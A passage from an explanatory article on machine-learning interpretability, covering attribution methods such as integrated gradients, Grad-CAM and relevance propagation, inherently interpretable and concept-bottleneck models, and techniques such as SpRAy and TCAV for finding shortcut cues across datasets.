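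A computer approximates the integral by summing gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the true value. The scores should add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline, so a user can check their total and add more points if it is wrong. This checks only the arithmetic, so the total can be correct even when the baseline is badly chosen.

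The researchers also used the method to find a wrong cue in a model they had trained to predict what kind of answer a question requires. The model treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a model of chemical molecules, atoms with different neighbours received identical scores, which led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, short for "gradient-weighted class activation mapping", uses gradients to produce a coarse map that scores regions of an image rather than single pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues designed it in *Grad-CAM* (2016) for convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small pattern detectors. Each detector produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing where in the image its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer because the detectors there respond to complex patterns,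 such as parts of objects, and their feature maps still show where those patterns are.

The method first calculates how strongly each feature map *Aₖ* affects the score *y* for the chosen class, by averaging the gradient over all *Z* positions in the grid. It then adds up the maps in proportion to these weights and sets negative totals to zero, an operation known as ReLU:

*wₖ* = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*y*/∂*Aₖ*(*u*, *v*)

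Heat map = ReLU(Σ *wₖAₖ*)

Suppose the network has one map for snowy texture with a weight of 0.7, one for fur with a weight of 0.2, and one for husky-like face markings with a weight of −0.3. Where a map detects its pattern, its value is 1. The snow gets a heat of 0.7 and the animal's body gets 0.2. The face has both fur and markings, so its total is −0.1. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative totals to zero because they want to show only evidence for the chosen class. The face therefore looks irrelevant on the heat map, although it lowered the wolf score.

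Grad-CAM is fast, and its maps differ clearly between classes. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, it highlights the cat for the label "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer", whereas some finer pixel-level methods produce nearly identical maps for both. However, the heat map for the networks in the paper has only 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide. Such a map could highlight the corner with the horse tag, but a person would still have to look at the photograph to see what was there.

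Many newer image models are vision transformers, which split a picture into patches and repeatedly exchange information between them. Grad-CAM relies on convolutional feature maps, which these models lack, so anyone applying it to them has to choose a substitute. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes six places in a transformer block that could supply one. It also examines 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a close relative on such models, and most did not fully explain how they had adapted the method. Two heat maps labelled "Grad-CAM" may therefore come from different calculations.

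### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and divides it among the units of the layer below, repeating this until it reaches the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total to stay the same at every layer, so that the pixel scores add up to the output. A common rule for the division is:

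*Rᵢ* = Σⱼ (*zᵢⱼ* / Σₕ *zₕⱼ*) · *Rⱼ*

Here *Rⱼ* is the relevance of a unit in the upper layer, and *zᵢⱼ* is the amount that unit *i* in the layer below contributed to it. Each upper unit's relevance is divided among the lower units in proportion to their contributions, and each lower unit adds up the shares it receives.

The four wolf scores could come from a tiny network. One unit detects snow and adds 0.60 to the output, and another detects the animal and adds 0.10. A third unit responds only when both are visible and adds 0.10, and a constant adds the last 0.10. For the full photograph, the rule divides the output of 0.90 among the three units in the ratio 6:1:1, giving 0.675, 0.1125 and 0.1125. It then splits the third unit's share equally between the snow and the animal. The snow gets about 0.73 and the animal about 0.17, for a total of 0.90.

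This total is the whole score, not the rise of 0.80 from a picture with both parts hidden. The method does not need such a picture, but it still makes an implicit comparison, which Lundberg and Lee describe as being between the network and a reference state where every neuron is at zero.

The scores also depend on how the network is built. In another network, the snow unit might add 0.70, the animal unit 0.10 and the constant 0.10, while a third unit subtracts 0.10 when snow appears without the animal. This network gives the same four outputs, but relevance propagation now gives about 0.79 to the snow and 0.11 to the animal. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it a fault if a method gives different scores for two networks that agree on every possible input. They argue that an explanation should depend only on what a model computes.

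Conservation alone does not determine the scores, and Bach and colleagues stress that different algorithms can satisfy the constraints in their definition with different results. Researchers often combine several rules, so naming relevance propagation alone does not fully describe how a heat map was made. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, used one rule for the final layer and another for the convolutional layers. The rule for the final layer adds a small number to the denominator, which prevents very large scores when positive and negative contributions almost cancel.

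### What counts as hidden

The worked example assumed a score of 0.10 with both parts hidden. In practice, that score depends on what replaces the hidden parts. Suppose a user covers them with light grey, and the classifier responds to the grey partly as it would to snow. The score might then be 0.40 with both parts hidden and 0.50 with only the animal visible, while the other two scores stay the same. The snow's Shapley value would fall from 0.65 to 0.35, even though the photograph and classifier are the same.

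In LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues grey out the patches they hide, whereas Lundberg and Lee describe the method as replacing each patch with the average of its neighbouring pixels. With that replacement, a patch in the middle of a snowfield would become nearly white and still look like snow, so it would get a low score even if the prediction depended on it.

Integrated gradients has a similar problem with its baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image or, for text, a zero vector in place of each word. The formula for a pixel's score multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore always score zero, even if they form the letters of a copyright tag that the classifier relies on. A baseline of random noise would avoid this, although Sundararajan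 and colleagues note that black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

Features that occur together raise another question about absence. Take the earlier snow detector, tested on equal numbers of wolves and huskies, with 95% of the wolves and 5% of the huskies in snow. If it outputs 1 for "wolf" and 0 for "husky", its average output is 0.50, so a photograph of a wolf in snow has a rise of 0.50 to explain. There are two common ways to fill in a hidden feature:

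- *Ignore the correlation.* The method takes the missing value from a randomly chosen picture. Knowing that the animal is a wolf then makes no difference to the expected output. The snow gets a Shapley value of 0.50 and the animal gets 0.
- *Respect the correlation.* The method averages over pictures that match the visible features. Knowing that the animal is a wolf then raises the expected output to 0.95, because most wolves stand in snow. The snow gets 0.275 and the animal gets 0.225.

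The second result gives the animal almost half the credit even though the classifier completely ignores it, which could easily mislead a developer looking for shortcuts. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values in this second way, but the estimates they use in practice often assume that features are independent, which amounts to the first. This approximation is safer than the definition for detecting a shortcut, but it may test the model on combinations of features unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that these combinations could distort the scores.

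The choice of parts also limits what an explanation can show. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tint covers the whole picture, so no list of visible and hidden patches can describe it. LIME would still produce scores, but they would highlight places in the picture even though the cue was its colour. The difference between sunny and cloudy pictures in the tank story would cause the same problem. A heat map works better for a cue with a definite location, such as the horse tag.

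Users often leave these choices to the software. A benchmark in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used standard libraries with default settings: 5,000 altered samples for LIME, 50 steps from a baseline of zero for integrated gradients, and 100 background examples to fill in hidden features for Kernel SHAP. Defaults make results easier to compare, but a baseline of zero that is sensible for one dataset may be an extreme value in another.

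### Which methods people use

Feature attribution remained common in 2025 and 2026. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods, and 24 of them had used feature attribution in a recent project. Respondents named 16 techniques. The survey is small, and people who find explanations useful may have been more likely to answer it.

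For tables of numbers, such as patient records, SHAP is usually the most popular method. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, a review of health research, found that 21 of the 22 studies with explanations used SHAP, with a marked increase in 2025. In *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026), the figure was 26 of 56. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) found that 39 of 56 papers applying explanation methods to scientific discovery used SHAP, but "SHAP" was one of the search terms, so this share is probably too high.

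Grad-CAM is the most common of these methods in medical imaging. Of the 32 studies in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, 21 used Grad-CAM or a close relative, five used relevance propagation and two used SHAP. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* found Grad-CAM in 31 of 47 studies that explained their models, and LIME in only one. LIME is more common in work on language. In interviews with 15 specialists for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), eight mentioned SHAP, seven mentioned LIME and six mentioned gradient-based methods such as integrated gradients.

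These counts come mostly from medical research, and they may lag behind current practice because reviews include older studies. They also vary by field. In *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, 45 of 61 studies with explanations ranked features by their importance to the model, and only nine used SHAP. Many researchers provide no explanation. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, only 40 of the 213 studies used any explanation method.

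Popularity is not good evidence that a method works well. When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked people why they had chosen their method, 53% cited ease of use or good documentation, 47% cited popularity, and only 29% cited rigorous research. Machine-learning researchers have partly turned to other approaches. Of 617 papers on explainability at three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, 18% dealt with feature attribution, compared with 31% on concept-based explanations and 19% on mechanistic interpretability.

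## Can a model be built so that people can read its reasoning directly?

Feature attribution estimates which inputs influenced a finished model's output, without changing the model. Some researchers want to avoid this estimate by building inherently interpretable models, which are simple or structured enough that their workings serve as the explanation. Their best-known example comes from the 1990s, when several models learned to treat asthma as protective for people with pneumonia.

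### The asthma error

Researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of predicting which hospital patients would die. It used records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, with 46 variables per patient, including age, blood pressure and asthma. The methods performed almost equally well. Of the roughly 30% of test patients whom each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

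Caruana, a member of that team, later described a problem that such scores do not show. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one method produced readable if-then rules, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If hospitals had relied on a model with this rule to send low-risk patients home, asthmatic patients would have been denied the treatment that kept their risk low.

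The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the researchers assumed that the networks had also learned that asthma lowers the risk. They knew how to fix that error, for example by removing the asthma variable, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what other errors needed fixing. A network might also have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant women received more intensive care too. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had made the same error about asthma, but they could correct it by changing a single weight.

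The asthma rule is poorly documented in print. Caruana and colleagues cite an earlier paper on the rule-learning program, *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995), which lists asthma among the inputs but prints no rule about it. The pattern the rule describes is well supported, however. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the same hospital data, a history of asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death after adjustment for the other recorded risk factors.

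Unlike the horse tag, this error could easily go undetected in an external test, because other hospitals probably also treat asthmatic patients with pneumonia intensively. The doctors needed to know how patients would fare at home, but the data recorded their outcomes in hospital. Ambrosino and colleagues had already named this mismatch as a limitation of their study.

### How an additive model shows the error

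Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data with a generalised additive model, which adds up one contribution from each feature:

Log-odds of death = *β*₀ + Σ *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of dying to the chance of surviving. The constant *β*₀ sets the baseline, and the curve *fⱼ* shows how much each value of feature *j* raises or lowers the risk. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The researchers also added terms for ten pairs of features and displayed them as heat maps.

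Suppose the baseline is −2.2, equivalent to a 10% risk of death. In the 2015 model, being 86 years old adds about 0.35, which raises the risk to 13.6% if the other features contribute nothing. A 20% reduction in the odds for asthma would subtract 0.22 and lower the risk to 11.2%. A doctor looking at the asthma graph would see that it wrongly lowers the risk. Setting the asthma term to zero returns the risk to 13.6%, and changing it to +0.22 raises the risk to 16.4%. The size of the correction has to come from medical knowledge, because the data do not show how asthmatic patients do without hospital care.

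Editing the curve is safer than deleting the asthma column and retraining. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a correlated feature can change the remaining curves, so a variable such as wheezing might then account for part of asthma's effect. The correction would probably lower the model's score on a held-out test set, because the asthmatic patients in that set received the same intensive care.

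The readable model was also accurate. The researchers measured the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for one who survived. The additive model with pairs scored 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two methods that combine many decision trees. The comparison did not include a neural network, but the abstract of a 2017 talk, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, describes the additive model as equal to the best networks from the original project.

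The curves showed two patterns that the 1990s team had missed, even though it had readable rules. A history of chest pain and chronic lung disease both seemed to protect patients, probably because they too led to earlier or more intensive care. In the 2025 analysis, chest pain was associated with more than 30% lower odds of death, and lung disease with 18% lower odds. A readable model lets people find such errors, but only if they look at the right curve and know enough medicine to doubt it.

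Reading a model's reasoning directly becomes harder as the model grows. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features. The additive model matched the best method, but it had more than 4,000 terms. The researchers showed the six terms that added most to the predicted risk for each of three patients, and did not try to examine the model as a whole.

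### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made a general argument for preferring readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She objects to the common practice of training an opaque model and then a second, simpler one to explain it. The simpler model cannot match the original everywhere; if it did, the original would be unnecessary. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and a user may not know which cases those are.

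Even an explanation that always gives the same answers as the model may misdescribe how the model reached them. Suppose a program predicts arrests from age and criminal record, which are both correlated with race. A second model could reproduce many of its predictions from race alone, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the program used race. Rudin also shows two nearly identical heat maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". Each map shows which parts of the photograph the network used as evidence, but not how it used them.

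Rudin argues that readable models are not necessarily less accurate than opaque ones, especially for tables whose columns already have a clear meaning. Greater accuracy is the usual defence of opaque models. In her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance much more.

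Her most striking example is a competitor to COMPAS, the program for predicting reoffending. An algorithm called CORELS searches for a short list of rules that minimises:

Share of cases misclassified + *λ* × number of rules

If *λ* is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, the resulting rules predicted arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. According to Rudin, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. But COMPAS is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin notes that its documentation suggests the model would otherwise be readable. The comparison is therefore a better argument against secrecy than against complex machine learning.

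Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist in many fields. A limited dataset often allows many different models with almost the same accuracy, and she calls this group of models a Rashomon set. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to include a simple model. She therefore suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version of the rule would require organisations to report how well readable models perform on the same task.

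### Where the argument is weaker

Rudin's argument is well supported for tables of meaningful measurements. The 2025 analysis by Lengerich and colleagues again found additive models comparable in accuracy to neural networks and a popular tree-based method. The Rashomon argument makes such results plausible but does not guarantee them for a particular task. Finding the simple model can also take more computing and expertise than training an opaque one, as Rudin acknowledges. She considers this worthwhile when a mistake could harm someone's health or take away their freedom.

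Images are harder because a single pixel has no stable meaning. A wolf's muzzle can appear anywhere in a photograph, so a separate curve for each pixel would be useless to a reader and make a poor classifier. Rudin agrees that limiting a model to a few pixels would not make it readable, and that computer vision has no clear definition of interpretability.

Much of the meaning of a sentence depends on how its words combine. An additive model with one term per word gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same score. Adding a term for every pair of words in a 10,000-word vocabulary would create about 50 million terms, too many for anyone to read. A model with one term per word may still be enough to sort messages by topic, and if the atheism classifier had been built this way, people could have seen its large weight for "Posting". But such a model could not translate a document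 or answer a question about it.

An imperfect explanation can also help find a fault, as with the horse tag, if editing the input then confirms the fault. This answers Rudin's objection for a developer who can run such a test, but it does little for a defendant who receives an explanation and has no access to the model.

### Prototypes and named concepts

People can follow an image model's reasoning only if it uses features that mean more to them than pixels. Rudin favours prototype networks, which select typical parts of each class from the training pictures, such as the head of a blue jay. The network classifies a new photograph by comparing its parts with these prototypes and adding up the weighted similarities for each species. It might identify a clay-coloured sparrow by matching its head, throat and feathers to those in training photographs.

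Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were derived from. A prototype network trained on the horse photographs might use the tag as a typical part of a horse picture, and a developer could then easily spot it. But an ordinary deep network still computes the similarities, so a reader can see which two parts matched but not whether they matched in shape, colour or something else.

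A concept bottleneck model uses named properties instead of picture parts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, build theirs in two steps. One network predicts a list of concepts from the image, such as "black wings" or "narrow joint space", and a second, smaller part predicts the answer from those concepts alone. The developer needs training pictures with labels for both the concepts and the answer. The researchers compared three ways of training:

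- *Independent*: the second part learns from the true concept labels.
- *Sequential*: the second part learns from the first part's predictions of the concepts.
- *Joint*: both parts learn together, minimising the error in the answer plus *λ* times the error in the concepts.

The researchers tested the models on two tasks. The first was grading knee arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, using 36,369 data points from knee X-rays and ten concepts that radiologists had assessed. The second was recognising 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes. For a third test, they cut the birds out and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Each species had its own kind of background in the training pictures, but the pairings were shuffled in the test pictures, so a black-billed cuckoo shown on a forest path in training might appear in a coffee shop in the test.

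| Model | Knee X-rays: root-mean-square error in grade | Birds: wrong species | Birds with shuffled backgrounds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, where doctors already define the grade by features such as bone spurs. On the ordinary bird photographs, it raised the error rate by 2 to 7 percentage points. These results are consistent with Rudin's claim that there is no *necessary* trade-off between accuracy and readability, but the bird results show that a readable layer can reduce accuracy.

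The shuffled backgrounds directly test the problem in the snow classifier, and the bottleneck models did clearly better. Several species share an attribute such as black wings, so it appeared against several backgrounds in training, which made the background a less reliable cue for it. Still, the bottleneck models got almost half the birds wrong. Their average error on the concepts was about 7%, or about eight wrong attributes per bird, compared with about 3% on ordinary photographs. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

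### Correcting a concept

Someone using a bottleneck model can correct a single concept it predicts. If the model mistakes a blemish on an X-ray for a bone spur, a radiologist can correct the value of "bone spur" and see how the predicted grade changes. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concept values with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

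No radiologist took part in the simulation. For the birds, Koh and colleagues assumed that experts never misidentify a concept and that all birds of a species share the same attributes, which they describe as optimistic. When they gave the concepts too little weight in training a joint model, replacing its predicted concepts with the true values slightly increased the error on the X-rays. A correction also fixes only that one case, so the model will make the same mistake on the next similar X-ray unless a developer retrains it.

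### When concepts carry hidden information

Corrections can fail because a concept score may contain information about something other than the named concept, a problem researchers call concept leakage. Suppose a wolf classifier has the concept "long muzzle" and no concept for snow. The first part could output 0.80 for a long muzzle without snow and 0.90 for a long muzzle in snow. A reader would take both as "yes", but the second part could treat anything above 0.85 as evidence of a wolf. The classifier would then still be using snow to identify wolves, through the muzzle score.

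*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model predicts that a person is male by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Such a model can predict the concepts and the answer accurately, so ordinary testing may not reveal the problem. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) looked for the image evidence behind the concepts using post hoc explanations, the kind that bottleneck models were supposed to replace. They concluded from these that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

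*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as accuracy beyond what the best possible predictor could achieve from the true concepts. If the true concepts allow at most 80% and the model reaches 85%, the extra five points must come from other information. But a model that reaches 78% scores zero on this measure even if it also uses hidden information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* instead starts with the concepts least related to the answer. If a classifier does better with the model's predictions of those concepts than with their true values, the predictions must contain extra information.

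Independent training offers some protection, because the second part is trained only on true labels and so cannot learn to decode anything hidden in the scores. But on the ordinary birds, the independently trained model's error rate was about 4 percentage points higher than the jointly trained model's. Leakage may explain some of that gap, since joint training can change the concepts to improve the model's answers.

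Other remedies change the design:

- *Add unnamed concepts.* *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a proposal to give extra information its own place, so that it need not hide in the named concepts. The reader then has to interpret the unnamed ones.
- *Restrict each score.* The "minimal" models in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also train a predictor in the opposite direction, from each concept to its internal score. This discourages the score from varying with anything else.
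- *Limit the connections.* *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* constrains which concepts may influence one another and the answer, and reports less leakage as a result.

A low leakage score does not guarantee a readable model. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs on leakage, which is how much more information the predicted concepts held about the answer than the true concepts did. The original bottleneck scored 0.052 and two more elaborate versions scored about 0.10. An energy-based model, which measures how well an image, its concepts and an answer fit together, scored 0.002 because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concepts therefore did not explain the answer. The comparison used a single training run, so the differences between the other three designs may not be reliable.

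*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that forcing a model to rely on the bottleneck alone can substantially reduce its performance. If the list of concepts omits something the task requires, the developer has to accept lower accuracy, allow some leakage or find better concepts.

### Concepts proposed by language models

Finding and labelling concepts takes a lot of human work, and *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) lists the need for these labels as a main limitation of bottleneck models. Newer versions automate much of this work. A developer asks a language model which visible properties distinguish, say, a wolf from a husky. A model trained to match pictures with text, such as CLIP, then scores each photograph for each property, and a simple classifier combines the scores. The designs cited in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support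 Systems?* (2026) include several of this type and one that refines the automatically generated concepts with a few human labels.

This makes bottleneck models practical for tasks where nobody has labelled any concepts, but it weakens the link between a concept's name and its score. The language model might propose "snowy background" as a property of wolves, and a developer could see that in the list and delete it. It would be much harder to notice if CLIP gave "thick grey fur" a higher score whenever there was snow in the picture. To check, the developer would need photographs with and without snow, correctly labelled for the fur.

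## How are shortcuts found across a whole dataset, and can they be removed?

To find out whether a model relies on a shortcut, a developer has to look at many heat maps, because most pictures may not contain the cue. Only about a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC carried the copyright tag. If a cue appears in a share *p* of the pictures, the chance that *n* randomly chosen heat maps all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Ten heat maps of horse photographs would all miss the tag about 11% of the time, and a hundred heat maps would all miss a cue present in 1% of pictures about 37% of the time. The developer also has to recognise the cue on sight and repeat the search for every category.

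Methods for examining a whole dataset at once differ mainly in how much the developer must already suspect about the shortcut, as do methods for repairing the model afterwards.

### Sorting heat maps into groups

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts heat maps so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. It has five steps:

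1. Compute a heat map for every picture in a category, using layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink the heat maps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar they are to one another.
4. Use these similarities to decide how many groups there are and which heat maps belong to each.
5. Show the groups to a person, who decides whether each one reflects a sensible rule.

For heat maps *hᵢ* and *hⱼ*, a common measure of similarity is:

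*sᵢⱼ* = exp(−‖*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*‖² / 2*σ*²)

The similarity score is close to 1 for nearly identical heat maps and close to 0 for very different ones. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain how the heat maps are grouped. The software puts the similarities in a matrix *S*, puts the row totals of *S* on the diagonal of a second matrix *D*, and finds the eigenvalues of *L* = *I* − *D*⁻¹*S*. Each separate group produces one eigenvalue at or near zero. Suppose two heat maps highlight a corner and two highlight a horse, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0 between the pairs. Ignoring each map's similarity to itself, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The jump after the second zero indicates two groups.

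Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to the Fisher-vector classifier's heat maps for horse pictures and found four strategies. The classifier relied on a horse and rider, on hurdles and other riding equipment, on a tag in upright pictures, or on a tag in wide ones. The pictures with tags probably split into two groups because the tag's position depends on the shape of the picture.

SpRAy also exposed the shortcut that the deep neural network used to recognise aeroplanes. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the borders of the others. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a cue. The researchers had already inspected heat maps for all 20 categories by eye and missed this. When they changed the padding method, the network's output changed strongly, which confirmed the finding.

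Grouping heat maps by position works best for cues that stay in one place. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a skin-lesion classifier. SpRAy grouped the pictures that had a black circle around the lesion, but pictures containing a ruler stayed scattered, since a ruler can lie anywhere. The ruler pictures formed a group only when the researchers clustered relevance scores from deeper in the network, where units respond to a pattern wherever it appears.

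A developer who looks only for unusual groups can also miss very common cues. The researchers added noise to half the heart recordings of one condition. SpRAy grouped these recordings together, but they did not stand out as outliers because the model treated so many examples the same way.

### Testing a named concept

A developer who already suspects a cue can test it with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method Kim and colleagues published in 2018. The developer collects pictures with and without a concept, such as snow, records how the units in one layer of the network respond, and then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of responses. The concept activation vector *v* is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, and moving along it should correspond to adding snow.

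The next step is to measure how the model's output *f* changes along that direction. If *a*(*x*) is the layer's response to picture *x*, the sensitivity is:

*S*(*x*) = ∇ₐ*f*(*a*(*x*)) · *v*

Suppose the layer has two units and the snow direction is (0.8, 0.6). If the gradient of the wolf score is (0.5, −0.2) for one photograph, the sensitivity is 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28, so a little more snow would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of photographs with a positive sensitivity, so it is 0.9 if a little more snow would raise the wolf score in 90 out of 100 photographs.

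Pahde and colleagues interpret a score of 0.5 as no reliance on the concept, and scores further from 0.5 as greater reliance. But the score depends only on the sign of each effect, so a tiny increase in every picture gives a score of 1, while large increases in half the pictures and large decreases in the rest give 0.5.

The learned direction can also be wrong. Suppose unit A responds to snow plus brightness, and unit B to brightness alone. Subtracting B from A detects snow best, so the classifier's direction is (1, −1). But adding snow changes only unit A, so the concept's actual direction is (1, 0). The variant Pattern-CAV avoids this error by measuring how each unit's response varies with the concept label. Pahde and colleagues recommend classifier weights for finding pictures that contain a concept, and Pattern-CAV for altering the model.

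### Tracing a prediction to its training examples

Influence functions look for the source of a prediction in the training data. They estimate how a model's error on one picture would change if the developer had left out a particular training example. Retraining the model without each example in turn would give the exact answer, but for a million examples this would take a million training runs. In 2017 Koh and Liang adapted an approximation from statistics to modern machine-learning models:

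Change in error ≈ (1/*n*) · ∇*L*(test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(train)

Here *n* is the number of training examples. The two gradients show how the errors on the test picture and on the training example change with the model's weights, and *H* describes the curvature of the average training error. A negative result means leaving out the example would reduce the error on the test picture.

If a classifier mistakes a husky in snow for a wolf, the training examples with the most negative scores would probably be wolves in snow. A developer could check what the top-ranked pictures have in common. The ranking does not identify the shared feature, though, and the wolves might also have similar coats or poses. Each picture's influence may be tiny, because the model would learn the same rule from the remaining wolves in snow. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where the error curves upwards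 in every direction. Deep networks often do not meet this condition, so the estimates can differ from the results of retraining.

### Searches of ImageNet

ImageNet is too large for anyone to inspect every heat map, so researchers have instead searched for the patterns that a trained network detects. Singla and Feizi (2022) used heat maps to show where individual units in a network responded. A person can then judge whether a unit detects part of the object or something that appears near it.

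Single units are hard to interpret because several may detect the same thing, and one may respond to several unrelated things. Neuhaus and colleagues (2023) therefore examined combinations of units, which they found with principal component analysis, a way to identify the directions in which responses vary most. According to Pahde and colleagues, Neuhaus's team considered the top 128 directions and ranked them by the model's confidence on example pictures, so that people could check the most suspicious first. With 128 directions for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, there would be 128,000 candidates.

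Neuhaus and colleagues also proposed a repair called SpuFix. Once a person has marked a direction as spurious for a category, SpuFix stops that direction from counting as evidence for the category. The method needs no retraining, but it fixes only cues that someone has recognised.

### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Many developers now start with a general model that someone else has trained on a large unlabelled dataset, then add a small classifier for their own task. The general model turns each picture into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a shortcut in the representation can affect every classifier built on it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such shortcuts before choosing a particular task.

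They used BiLRP, a version of relevance propagation that explains why a model treats two pictures as similar. A common measure of similarity multiplies the matching numbers in the model's representations of the two pictures and adds up the results. BiLRP divides each product among pairs of regions, one from each picture. Suppose one of these numbers is 2 for the first picture and 3 for the second, which adds 2 × 3 = 6 to the similarity. If a logo in the first picture accounts for 1 of the 2, and a logo in the second accounts for 2 of the 3, the pair of logos receives 1 × 2 = 2 of the 6.

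The researchers first examined PubMedCLIP, a model trained to match medical images with their captions. They added a classifier to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and tested it on 70 positive and 70 negative images. All the positive images came from one online collection, as did 25 of the negatives. The other 45 negatives came from an older hospital dataset.

The classifier scored 88.6% overall and was right about all 45 images from the older dataset. Among the 25 negatives from the same source as the positives, it gave false alarms for ten (40%). BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP treated COVID-19 images as similar because of writing on them. The overall score hid this problem because so many of the negatives were easy to recognise by their source.

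Kauffmann and colleagues then tested three general image models on eight truck categories and sixteen fish categories from ImageNet. BiLRP showed that CLIP, which also learns from captions, matched garbage trucks by a logo in the corner of the picture. All three models matched fish pictures by the people in them and largely ignored the fish. To measure the effect, the researchers added the logo to every truck picture, kept only the fish pictures that contained people, and rebalanced the fish categories.

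| Model | Trucks: original | Trucks: logo on all | Fish: original | Fish: people in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Network trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

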